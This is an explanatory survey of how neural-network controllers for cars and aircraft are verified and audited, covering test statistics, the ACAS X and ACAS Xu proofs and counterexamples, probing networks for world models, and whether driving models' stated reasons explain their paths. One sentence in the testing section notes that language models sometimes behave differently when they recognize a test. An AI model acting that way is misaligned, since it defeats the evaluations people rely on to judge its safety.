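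Engineers can avoid this problem by generating the images from a few numbers with stated ranges. In one contest benchmark, a generator turns a distance and four numbers that describe the environment into a picture of the car ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has only five inputs. The winner proved that the estimate was accurate enough in 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. But the proofs don't cover images that the generator can't produce.

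### Formal and probabilistic guarantees

Marzari and colleagues classify methods by whether they give a formal or a probabilistic guarantee, whether they cover one decision or a whole run, and how strong the guarantee is. A sound method never certifies an unsafe policy, and a complete method eventually answers every question. Passing ranges through a network without splitting is sound but incomplete, which is why it could not settle the braking example. For the car, the first two distinctions lead to four kinds of statement:

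| | One decision | A whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | No input in the set leads to an unacceptable command | No starting state in the set leads to a collision |
| Probabilistic | An unacceptable command has at most a stated probability | A collision has at most a stated probability |

Engineers can check a statement about a single decision using only the network and a set of inputs. To check one about a whole run, they also need a model of the surroundings or real-world trials. Methods for single decisions are the most mature. Only three methods in the survey's main comparison cover whole runs, and researchers have no standard benchmarks for them.

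Some methods look for every input on which a policy chooses an unacceptable action, instead of stopping at the first. Engineers can use the result to collect training data where the policy is weakest. On a small aircraft task, an exact method needed 6,352 seconds to find the full set of these inputs. A sampling method found about 90% of the set in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%.

Policies with memory are harder to verify because their commands also depend on earlier observations. Engineers have to describe every memory that a real drive could produce. If they include impossible memories to avoid missing real ones, the verifier may report failures that could never happen.

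### What a clean test record proves

Testing on real roads avoids the need for a model, since the road supplies the dynamics and the camera supplies the images. Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

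Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 emergency stops without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the car fails in at most 0.3% of such stops.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need:

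3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

The company would have to drive all of those miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the company would have to drive about 435 million miles.

Like conformal prediction, the calculation assumes that the trials resemble future use. Suppose a company tests its cars only where roads never freeze, and the policy causes one death per 1,000 miles on ice. If 1% of later driving is on ice, that amounts to one death per 100,000 miles, compared with the rate of at most one per 92 million estimated from 275 million test miles without a death.

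Engineers also have to start counting miles again whenever they retrain the policy. A fleet that drives a million miles a day and receives a new network every month collects only about 30 million miles per version. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper bound on the fatality rate is then about nine times the human rate.

Selection can mislead engineers too. If a company tests 20 versions that each fail often enough to have only a 5% chance of a clean record, on average one will pass by luck. Reporting only that version's results provides very little evidence that it is safe.

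Testing can't show how a system will behave in deployment if it behaves differently when it recognizes a test, as language models sometimes do. More trials of the same kind don't help, because they all sample how the system behaves when tested.

The trials also have to be closed-loop. Engineers can easily compare a policy's planned path with a human driver's recorded path, but Guan and colleagues warn that such comparisons often miss collisions. Small errors on a million recorded scenes therefore don't count as a million safe trials.

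### Testing in a simulator

Engineers can run far more trials in a simulator than on a road. Statistical model checking uses such trials to estimate or bound the probability that a system breaks its specification. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines this method with training. The algorithm first optimizes a neural network policy on a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. It tries random changes to the weights and moves toward those that perform better. Then it tests the policy on new random scenarios. If the policy fails any, the algorithm adds the failures to the training set and trains again.

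When a policy passes, Curcio and colleagues can state with 99% confidence that it breaks a safety rule or misses its performance target in at most 1% of scenarios. By the reasoning above, about 460 trials without a failure are enough, and their policies had to pass well over 1,000. But the confidence applies to each check separately. If the algorithm tests ten policies that don't meet this standard, the chance of accepting at least one could approach 10%, unless each check is stricter.

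On a simulated humanoid robot, their policy had a verified minimum reward of 12,240. The best of the ten conventional learning methods they compared it with had a reported average of 11,888 and no guaranteed minimum. On a four-legged robot, their verified minimum was 6,505, below the best conventional average of 10,133. Only six of 25 policies from a public collection passed the safety part of their test.

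Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or roughly 10,900 hours on one, whereas the conventional methods took between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics processor. Stricter guarantees would require even more computation, because the number of clean trials needed is inversely proportional to the permitted failure rate. A failure rate of one in a million would require about 4.6 million clean trials.

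The certificate for Curcio and colleagues' humanoid allows for failure in up to one scenario in a hundred, so it is weaker than their claim that the robot never falls, whatever its starting state.

This certificate doesn't require the policy to have an explicit model, but the simulator serves as one. It determines how the robot moves, where it starts and which disturbances it meets, and the certificate's 1% applies only to scenarios drawn from it. When Curcio and colleagues added random errors of about 1% to the sensors and motors and trained again, the humanoid's verified minimum fell to 10,978. They have not yet tested whether their policies transfer to physical robots. A real robot with looser joints or a more slippery floor than the simulated one could fall much more often than the certificate allows.

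## What does the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X show about proof?

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots when another aircraft is about to come too close and advise them how to avoid it. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to succeed TCAS, a warning system that dates from the 1970s. Engineers computed a table of advice from an explicit model of two aircraft. Researchers later compressed a table of this kind for drones into neural networks. Others have tried to prove both the table and the networks safe, and their attempts show how a guarantee can weaken when a policy is less directly based on the original model.

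ACAS X has an unusually clear specification. It should prevent near mid-air collisions whenever it can. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically (about 150 and 30 metres).

### From a model to a table

The engineers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For ACAS X, the state includes the aircraft's relative position, their speeds and the previous advisory. The actions are advisories such as "do not climb", or "clear of conflict", which means the pilot need not do anything. A near mid-air collision has a large negative reward. Alerting the pilot has a small negative reward, because pilots won't accept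 a system that constantly interrupts them.

A computer then scores every action in every state by dynamic programming, which means that it repeatedly applies the rule:

Q(state, action) = reward + γ × (average over next states of the best Q available there)

Q is the score, γ is the discount factor, and the average weights each next state by its probability. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer solved a simplified version with 36.4 million states in a few minutes. In their model, each aircraft's vertical acceleration takes a middle value with probability 1/2 and each of two extreme values with probability 1/4.

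An example with invented numbers shows how the scores trade collision risk against the number of advisories. Suppose a collision scores −1,000 and an advisory scores −1, with no discounting. If the pilot climbs now, the chance of a collision is 0.1%, so climbing scores −1 − 1 = −2 on average. If the system waits a second, there is a 50% chance that the intruder levels off and no advisory is needed, for a score of 0. Otherwise the pilot has to climb late, with a 0.25% chance of a collision, for an average score of −1 − 2.5 = −3.5. Waiting has the better average score, −1.75, even though its overall chance of a collision is 0.125%, higher than if the pilot climbs now.

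Engineers can't read the policy computed from such a model, even though they can read every assumption in the model itself. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports that the ACAS X table defines 29,212,664 regions, within which the system interpolates between stored scores. The paper describes verifying the table directly as intractable.

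### Checking the table against a simpler model

Jeannin and colleagues instead built a second model, with no probabilities and no penalty for issuing advisories. In this model, both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, and the intruder's vertical speed stays constant. The pilot responds to an advisory within a set delay, typically five seconds, then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft complies. For each advisory, they worked out the intruder positions from which no permitted response leads to a collision.

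Suppose an aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more, and the pilot responds immediately. If the aircraft accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, it reaches that climb rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It has gained 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. An intruder at the original height that closes at 200 feet per second covers about 1,110 feet in that time, so the advisory is safe if the intruder starts more than 500 + 1,110 = 1,610 feet away. Climbing harder only increases the separation.

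Jeannin and colleagues proved the general version of this argument with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Because the formulas are symbolic, engineers can reuse them when the table changes. They can check an advisory using only arithmetic, without simulating the rest of the encounter. A cluster of 480 processor cores took about eight days to check all 648 billion combinations of states scored in the tables.

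*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), an earlier account of the comparison, reported that 97.7% of these points were "safe or unresolvable" with a three-second pilot delay. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory failed the test although another would have passed. The 97.7% includes points at which no advisory passes the test, so the share proved safe is smaller. For about 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the 2016 article separately reports about 15 billion counterexamples and 10 to 13 billion unresolvable states, which leaves roughly 86% with a proof.

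One counterexample starts with two aircraft head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they pass after 20 seconds. The intruder starts 600 feet higher and descends at 25 feet per second, while the aircraft with ACAS X climbs at 33 feet per second. If both carry on, the climbing aircraft gains 660 feet, the intruder loses 500, and they pass safely, 560 feet apart. But the table issues an advisory not to climb. If the pilot complies, the aircraft levels off after about four seconds, 68 feet above its starting height. The intruder is 100 feet above that starting height when they pass, so the two aircraft are 32 feet apart.

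The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it. Engineers traced the problem in a similar encounter mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and began improving that estimate.

Many of the other counterexamples are less serious. ACAS X often waits or gives a mild advisory first, to be strengthened later, but this test assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second set of regions, which they call safeable, where a later advisory can still prevent a collision. The number of counterexamples fell from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. In one, an aircraft descends at 2,000 feet per minute while an intruder 300 feet above it descends at 3,000. The table advises the pilot to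 maintain the descent. No later advisory can then guarantee separation, because the strongest calls for a descent of only 2,500 feet per minute. An immediate advisory to climb would have worked.

So a table can be optimal in one model and unsafe in another. The results differ partly because the original model penalizes advisories and includes the probability that aircraft will level off on their own, and partly because the second model's conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Jeannin and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and checked only the stored points, and the advice between those points could still be unsafe. They describe the comparison as a thorough test rather than a verification of the table.

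### Compressing the table into 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, uses a table of scores to advise turns. The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced the number of scores by a factor of 180, but the remaining 600 million still took up over 2 gigabytes, and older certified flight computers could hold only about 120 megabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the scores.

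Small errors in the scores can change the advice, because the best two advisories often score almost the same. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with a heavier penalty for errors that favoured the wrong advisory. This raised the share of the table's turn advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74% to 90–94%. But running the network took 50 times as long as looking up the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Together these take up less than 3 megabytes and run slightly faster than the table lookup.

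In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.45 in 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. This is good evidence that the compression did little harm on average, but it does not rule out individual encounters in which the networks cause a collision.

### What Reluplex proved

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used an early network verifier of the same name to test ten properties of the 45 networks. Each property limits the advice a network may give within a specified range of positions and speeds.

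| Property | Networks where it was proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" has an acceptable score if the intruder is distant and much slower | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in that situation | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone flies | 42 | 0 | 0 |
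| Six properties that each concern a single network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers judged the 35 failures in the second row acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advisory. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

The completed checks took about ten days of computing time in total. By 2026 these properties had become a routine benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues allowed only 116 seconds per question.

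But faster proofs don't make the properties stronger. The third row covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Aircraft at the same altitude would come within 500 feet of each other in at most about 0.7 seconds. In that time, the strongest available turn, 3 degrees per second, would move the drone sideways by only about 10 feet. The network satisfies the property by advising a turn, but the turn comes too late to prevent a near mid-air collision. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore call such properties sanity checks.

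A model of flight can supply more useful properties. If a network gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an intruder that starts in the safeable region never causes a collision, because every step leaves another safe step available. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* to turn the regions from the earlier proofs into 42,032 questions for Reluplex. They tested simplified networks that advise climbs and descents, and found counterexamples for 3,957 of the questions. Some may be false alarms, since the team enlarged the unsafe regions to give them straight edges that Reluplex could handle. Even so, each counterexample identifies advice that is suspect because it might allow a collision.

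### Following the aircraft until they meet

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the 45 networks in closed loop, across the full range of speeds and directions for which the networks were trained. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real conditions are much harder, so a system should at least be safe under these.

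Their method works backward from a collision. They round positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the networks have only a finite number of possible inputs, and divide all possible collisions into small sets of states. For each set, a computer calculates where the aircraft would have been one second earlier and keeps only the states in which a network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this step until no states remain, which rules out that set of collisions, or until it reaches a starting position more than 60,760 feet away, beyond the networks' range. Any path it finds might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks.

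With a coarse grid, the method had 1,267,200 sets to check. It usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions. In one case, the drone flies slowly and the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone can't get out of the way in time. In another, the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into danger. A third ends in a collision after 159 seconds, just after the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one. At the switch, one of the inputs, the angle to the intruder, jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump is the cause.

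Random testing would have missed many of these cases. Under the same assumptions, 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude produced 17 collisions on average. With a vertical separation that shrinks during the encounter, the average was 0.07. Even in 150 million simulations at the same altitude, no collision involved a drone faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with a drone flying at 882 feet per second.

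Bak and Tran then restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system has no collisions in this range. At 964 feet per second, aircraft using the original networks could still collide. The proof applies to the original networks only if engineers add the rounding to the aircraft's software. It also checks for collisions only once a second, but two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

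The backward search works only because Bak and Tran had equations for how aircraft move, which the ten Reluplex properties leave out.

### How far the case carries over

The ACAS Xu networks differ from end-to-end policies because they copy a table that engineers computed from an explicit model, and they take distances, angles and speeds as inputs rather than raw sensor data. Bak and Tran could therefore calculate each network's exact inputs in any position. For a camera-based policy, they would also need a model of the images that the camera would produce.

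The networks were also an early prototype, so these collisions do not show that aircraft with ACAS X are unsafe. Bak and Tran analyzed the networks but not the table, so the collisions could come from the table itself or from compressing it into networks.

Closed-loop proofs can succeed on simpler systems. Julian and Kochenderfer proved safety for their own networks inspired by ACAS X, even with limited pilot delays and sensor errors. The horizontal version assumed fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. Some networks became unsafe when the researchers allowed a wider range of manoeuvres. One way to restore the guarantee was to lower the penalty for an advisory in the Markov decision process.

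The original problem is harder when the intruder turns. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated the prototype networks with random starting conditions. They found collisions at least 50 times as often when the intruder turned steadily as when it flew straight. They judged that the tools then available could not fully verify the closed-loop system, even for an intruder that flies straight.

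For the version that advises climbs and descents, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game and proves conditions under which the pilot can always avoid a collision, whatever the intruder does within stated limits. Some limit is necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a pursuer that is more manoeuvrable in every respect.

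*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks vertical-advice networks against a proved model of flight. It certifies some of them for intruders in level flight. In another case, it finds a network whose advice to a climbing pilot is to reverse into an unsafe descent.

Another approach keeps part of the table alongside the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid controller that uses the table's advice when the current situation falls within the stored part and runs the network otherwise. Researchers have drawn up a certification argument for an ACAS Xu controller of this kind, organized around the requirements of AS6983, a forthcoming standard that covers machine learning.

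## What can an auditor inspect in each kind of system?

Suppose an auditor wants to know why the car in the wet-road crash described earlier braked too late for a stopped van 35 metres away. The auditor has the car's logs, its software and a test track.

If the car ran on a written model, the log holds the estimated gap and speed at every step, the assumed deceleration, and the braking command. The auditor can put the logged numbers into the formula and get the same command. The accelerometer recorded 4 metres per second squared, but the formula uses 8, and the engineers' files show that this figure came from brake tests on a dry track. The auditor can then test each part separately: the brakes on a wet surface, the radar against a tape measure, and the formula with 4 in place of 8. If the radar had measured the gap to the van as 50 metres when it was really 35, the auditor would have found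 that fault in the same log.

If a car plans with a learned model, the auditor can also rerun the model from the logged moment and compare its prediction with what happened. If the model predicted that the car would lose 8 metres per second in the first second of braking and it lost 4, the model was wrong, and the auditor can check other wet-road recordings to see whether it usually is. But no single weight in the network represents the 8. The closest thing to a named assumption is the training data, which might contain hardly any wet roads. The auditor may even need the kind of translation that Peper and colleagues describe to read the predicted speed. If the engineers used the model only to train the policy, the model played no part in this stop. The policy could have learned to brake late on wet roads because of the model's errors, but the auditor would have to test the policy to find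 out.

When an end-to-end car brakes late for a van on a wet road, the auditor has the recorded video and commands. Replaying the video through the network reproduces the late braking command but doesn't explain it. The network may have missed the van, misjudged its distance, braked as if the road were dry, or copied human drivers who brake late. The auditor's main tool is to change the images, for instance by making the road look dry, and see whether the command changes.

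Many end-to-end systems now let an auditor inspect a little more than this. Guan and colleagues describe designs that keep intermediate outputs, such as detected objects and maps of occupied space, but train all the parts together to produce a good plan. The auditor can check whether the van was among the detected objects, but it is harder to establish whether the plan depended on that detection.

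### Explicit designs that are hard to read

A system can have an explicit model and still be hard to inspect. With the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, for example, anyone can look up the advice it gives, but the reason for that advice is an average over a huge number of possible futures.

The weights in a controller's objective pose a different problem, because an auditor can read them but cannot test whether they are right. Suppose the penalty for braking is the square of the deceleration, so a full stop at 8 metres per second squared has a penalty of 64, and the penalty for a collision is C. If a faint radar echo has a 2% chance of being a real obstacle, ignoring it has an average penalty of 0.02 × C, so the car brakes only if C is above 3,200. At C = 3,000 it drives on. No track test can show that 3,000 is wrong, because C is not a measurement, so the auditor can only ask who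 chose it and why.

Modules that work separately can also fail when combined. Guan and colleagues note that planners may receive delayed or simplified information from earlier modules. Suppose an object tracker waits 0.3 seconds to confirm a detection, and the planner treats the reported gap as current. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the van is 6 metres closer than the planner assumes, although both modules pass their own tests. Zou adds that a company's simulator, planner, run-time monitor and safety documents may each define the limits of safe operation differently, so an auditor who inspects only one of them could miss the conflict.

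### Looking for a model inside the network

An end-to-end network might still contain a world model that an auditor could read out. Researchers usually look for one by training a probe, a small model that predicts some fact about the world from the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). The probe is often a weighted sum of those activations. If it predicts accurately on new data, the activations contain information about that fact.

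In an influential early case, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in the board game Othello from transcripts of games, without giving it the board or the rules. In 2023 they reported that probes could recover the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When they changed the activations that encoded the position, the predicted moves changed to match the new position.

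*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed why such results can mislead. The networks in its Manhattan directions experiment, described earlier, almost always chose legal turns, and a probe found the current intersection more than 90% of the time. Legal moves are weak evidence that a system tracks the state of its world. In a variant of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

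Their stricter test compares two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. A network trained on shortest routes scored 10% on this test, and one trained on random walks through the city scored 50%. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When they replaced 10% of turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8% for the network trained on shortest routes but didn't change for the one trained on random walks. Training data made a similar difference for the Othello network. A version trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, while a version trained on artificial games did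 well.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later examined the random-walk network's activations and found a good map after all. They could identify the taxi's current location from the activations with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the encoded location, the network usually chose the turn that was right for the new one. The network made mistakes because it lost track of the taxi's location. The signals for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activations, and on long routes far from the destination, the signal for the true location weakens until the signal for another can override it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

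This overturns the earlier conclusion only for that network. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. The distinction matters to an auditor because a network with a wrong map needs different repairs from one that has a correct map but gets its position wrong, and the network's directions alone may not show which problem it has.

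Researchers have started to apply these methods to vehicles and robots. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied driving policies that receive vehicle positions rather than camera images, and trained probes to predict where neighbouring vehicles would be one to four seconds later. More training data improved both the driving and the decoded predictions, but before near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle appeared too late. When the researchers edited the activations to correct a wrong prediction, the car's own decoded plan often shifted to a safer path. An auditor of the late stop would want this kind of finding because it links a bad plan to a specific wrong prediction, although it concerns the plan inside the network rather than a car's behaviour on the road.

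*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) found that a robot policy's activations contain information about how the scene will change from one step to the next. This doesn't show that the policy uses the information. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) proposes running probes on a robot policy while it works, which could give an auditor a log of the quantities they decode.

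All these probes find only what researchers look for. Beckmann and colleagues knew the true map and the taxi's position at every step, so they knew what to look for. An auditor who trains probes only for distance and speed won't discover that the network was reacting to the van's shadow.

### A proof that capable agents encode a model

A probe also needs access to the network's weights. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions an agent's choices are enough to reveal its world model.

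Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other and the probabilities never change. The agent observes the state fully and doesn't choose at random. It can accept goals made of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then that one", including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. It must achieve each goal with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

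|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose hard braking on a certain wet road causes a skid 20% of the time. If the agent handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1, the estimated skid rate is within 6 percentage points of the true rate.

The method works by offering the agent either-or choices. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, give a simple version. Ask the agent to make n hard stops of which either exactly r or exactly r + 1 end in a skid, whichever it prefers. The two goals begin with different actions, so its first move reveals which one it is pursuing. The larger number of skids is the more likely outcome when:

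P > (r + 1)/(n + 1)

The auditor raises r until the agent switches to the smaller number. With nine stops and a true P of 0.35, a perfect agent prefers three skids to both two and four, so P must lie between 0.3 and 0.4. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point, which makes the estimate less precise.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals that their next action can achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent reveal nothing about the probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action is best. For example, if braking is always more likely than coasting to keep the gap open for the next moment, the agent should brake whether the brakes work 99% of the time or 30%. A policy that reacts well from moment to moment may therefore contain no model to extract.

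The conditions are strict, but the method tolerates some violations. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

### What a recovered model would be worth

Richens and colleagues suggest that extracted models could help people check the plans of agents that know more about a domain than their supervisors do. This would be useful because the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable, but it would help less in auditing a crash.

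The bound in the earlier example is weak for rare events. If a skid has a probability of 0.1%, the bound allows an error of nearly 0.5 percentage points, almost five times that probability. Lu and colleagues prove a tighter bound for more common events. It reduces the allowed error in the 20% case from 6 percentage points to under 3, but is no tighter in the 0.1% case.

The theorem also recovers the true behaviour of the world, which is possible because the agent is competent, but an auditor is usually investigating a case where the agent was not. The agent's false model, in which wet brakes deliver 8, would explain the late stop. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure returns this model if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to it. The auditor would have to assume that they were, but a car might also have braked late because it planned badly with a correct model.

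This is also difficult in practice. A driving network that accepts only images and a route can't be given the goal of skidding exactly three times out of nine. Even if an agent accepts such goals, a grid of 10,000 combinations of gap and speed, with ten levels of braking, has 100,000 cases. Asking 100 questions about each would take ten million questions and produce another enormous table.

Lu and colleagues reduce the task by certifying one transition at a time. They study a common type of agent, whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state, and prove that any imperfect agent of this type must fall short of any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. It therefore makes sense to ask which parts of the world the agent models well. However, their algorithm takes the transition's true probability as an input. It can test an agent on facts the auditor has already measured,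 such as how often the car skids on a test track, but it can't discover new ones.

### Does the written reasoning explain the braking?

Some driving networks now write a reason before they choose a path, which appears to give the auditor the missing record. Nvidia's Alpamayo models are the best known. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a network that takes in camera images, writes a sentence such as "slow down for the stopped vehicle", and passes both the images and the sentence to a decoder that plots the next six seconds of driving. Nvidia presents readable reasons as an aid to interpretability and safety checks.

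The training data limit what these sentences can show. Human labellers watched two seconds of a recorded drive and listed what might affect the driver. They then watched the next six seconds, identified the driver's decision and wrote a reason that cited only items on their list. GPT-5 and similar models labelled most of the data in a similar way. The network therefore learned to write what an observer would consider a good reason. Nvidia later used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the reason and the path, and reports a 37% improvement in consistency.

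Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the stated decision affects the car's path. They changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how much further the path moved than it did after a rewording that kept the meaning. They compared this with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the car went to the side given in the unedited decision. The table gives results for three models on the same set of recorded drives.

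| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision (cameras blanked = 100%) | Effect of deleting the text | Path went to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but the path depends less on what the text says than on whether there is any text. This is probably because the images determine both the text and the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes architectures in which the text and the path come from the same visual features and neither depends on the other, so the text can describe the path accurately without influencing it.

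The Alpamayo models respond more to the content of their text, yet the side named in it predicts the side the car takes no better than chance. This measure may understate the agreement because it uses only the end of the path. On a road that bends right, a car that nudges left around a truck still ends up to the right of where it started. A weak response to rewritten text may also be acceptable, because a car should rely on its cameras when the text is false. But when the text has so little effect on the path, it is a poor guide to why the car moved.

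Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to erase the object that the text had named. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, but the path did not always change. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for a vehicle entering from the right, while the path stayed about the same.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on what was and wasn't influencing the car in recorded scenes. The models' scores barely correlated with their accuracy at predicting the car's path (−0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing, while a general-purpose model with the same language backbone scored 71%. Part of that gap may come from formatting, because unreadable answers counted as wrong. In a check on a single scene, replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning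 with contradictory text did not change its path. The larger experiment by Manalu and colleagues, which deserves more weight, found a modest effect.

If the car in the crash had output the explanation "slowing for the stopped van", the auditor could treat it as a hypothesis and test it by erasing the van from the video and rerunning the network.

### What certifiers ask for

Safety standards rarely name an architecture, but some designs can meet their requirements more easily than others. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), the main standard for electronic systems in cars, requires manufacturers to trace each safety requirement to the design and tests that satisfy it, and back again. This is easier with a written model, where "Brake when the gap falls below vτ + v²/(2a)" corresponds to a few lines of code and a set of tests, than with an end-to-end network, where no part implements that rule.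 The standard also recommends measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, which reveals little about a network that runs the same code for every image. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so a network that misses a van while working as designed falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to extend both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional form that can later become a full standard. It requires safety requirements for the AI component, control over the training and test data, and a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Learned systems can meet these requirements without readable weights. Designs with separate components still have an advantage under the specification, because "estimate the gap to within a metre" is easier to state and test than "drive safely".

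For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Its March 2024 guidance asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the data cover them, and demonstrate that the network performs well on data it has not seen. These demands suit networks with a few numerical inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu, because engineers can check whether the data cover every range, which nobody can do for all the images a camera might produce. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

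The United Nations sets vehicle rules that many countries adopt. Its Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, uses an explicit model to define which collisions a car must avoid. If a slower vehicle cuts in and the closing speed is v, the car must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds. Multiplying by v turns this into a distance:

gap > 0.35v + v²/(2 × 6)

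This is the formula for the braking car, with a delay of 0.35 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, it gives a distance of about 40 metres. An end-to-end car can pass the test by stopping in time, but the regulator needed a written model to set the limit.

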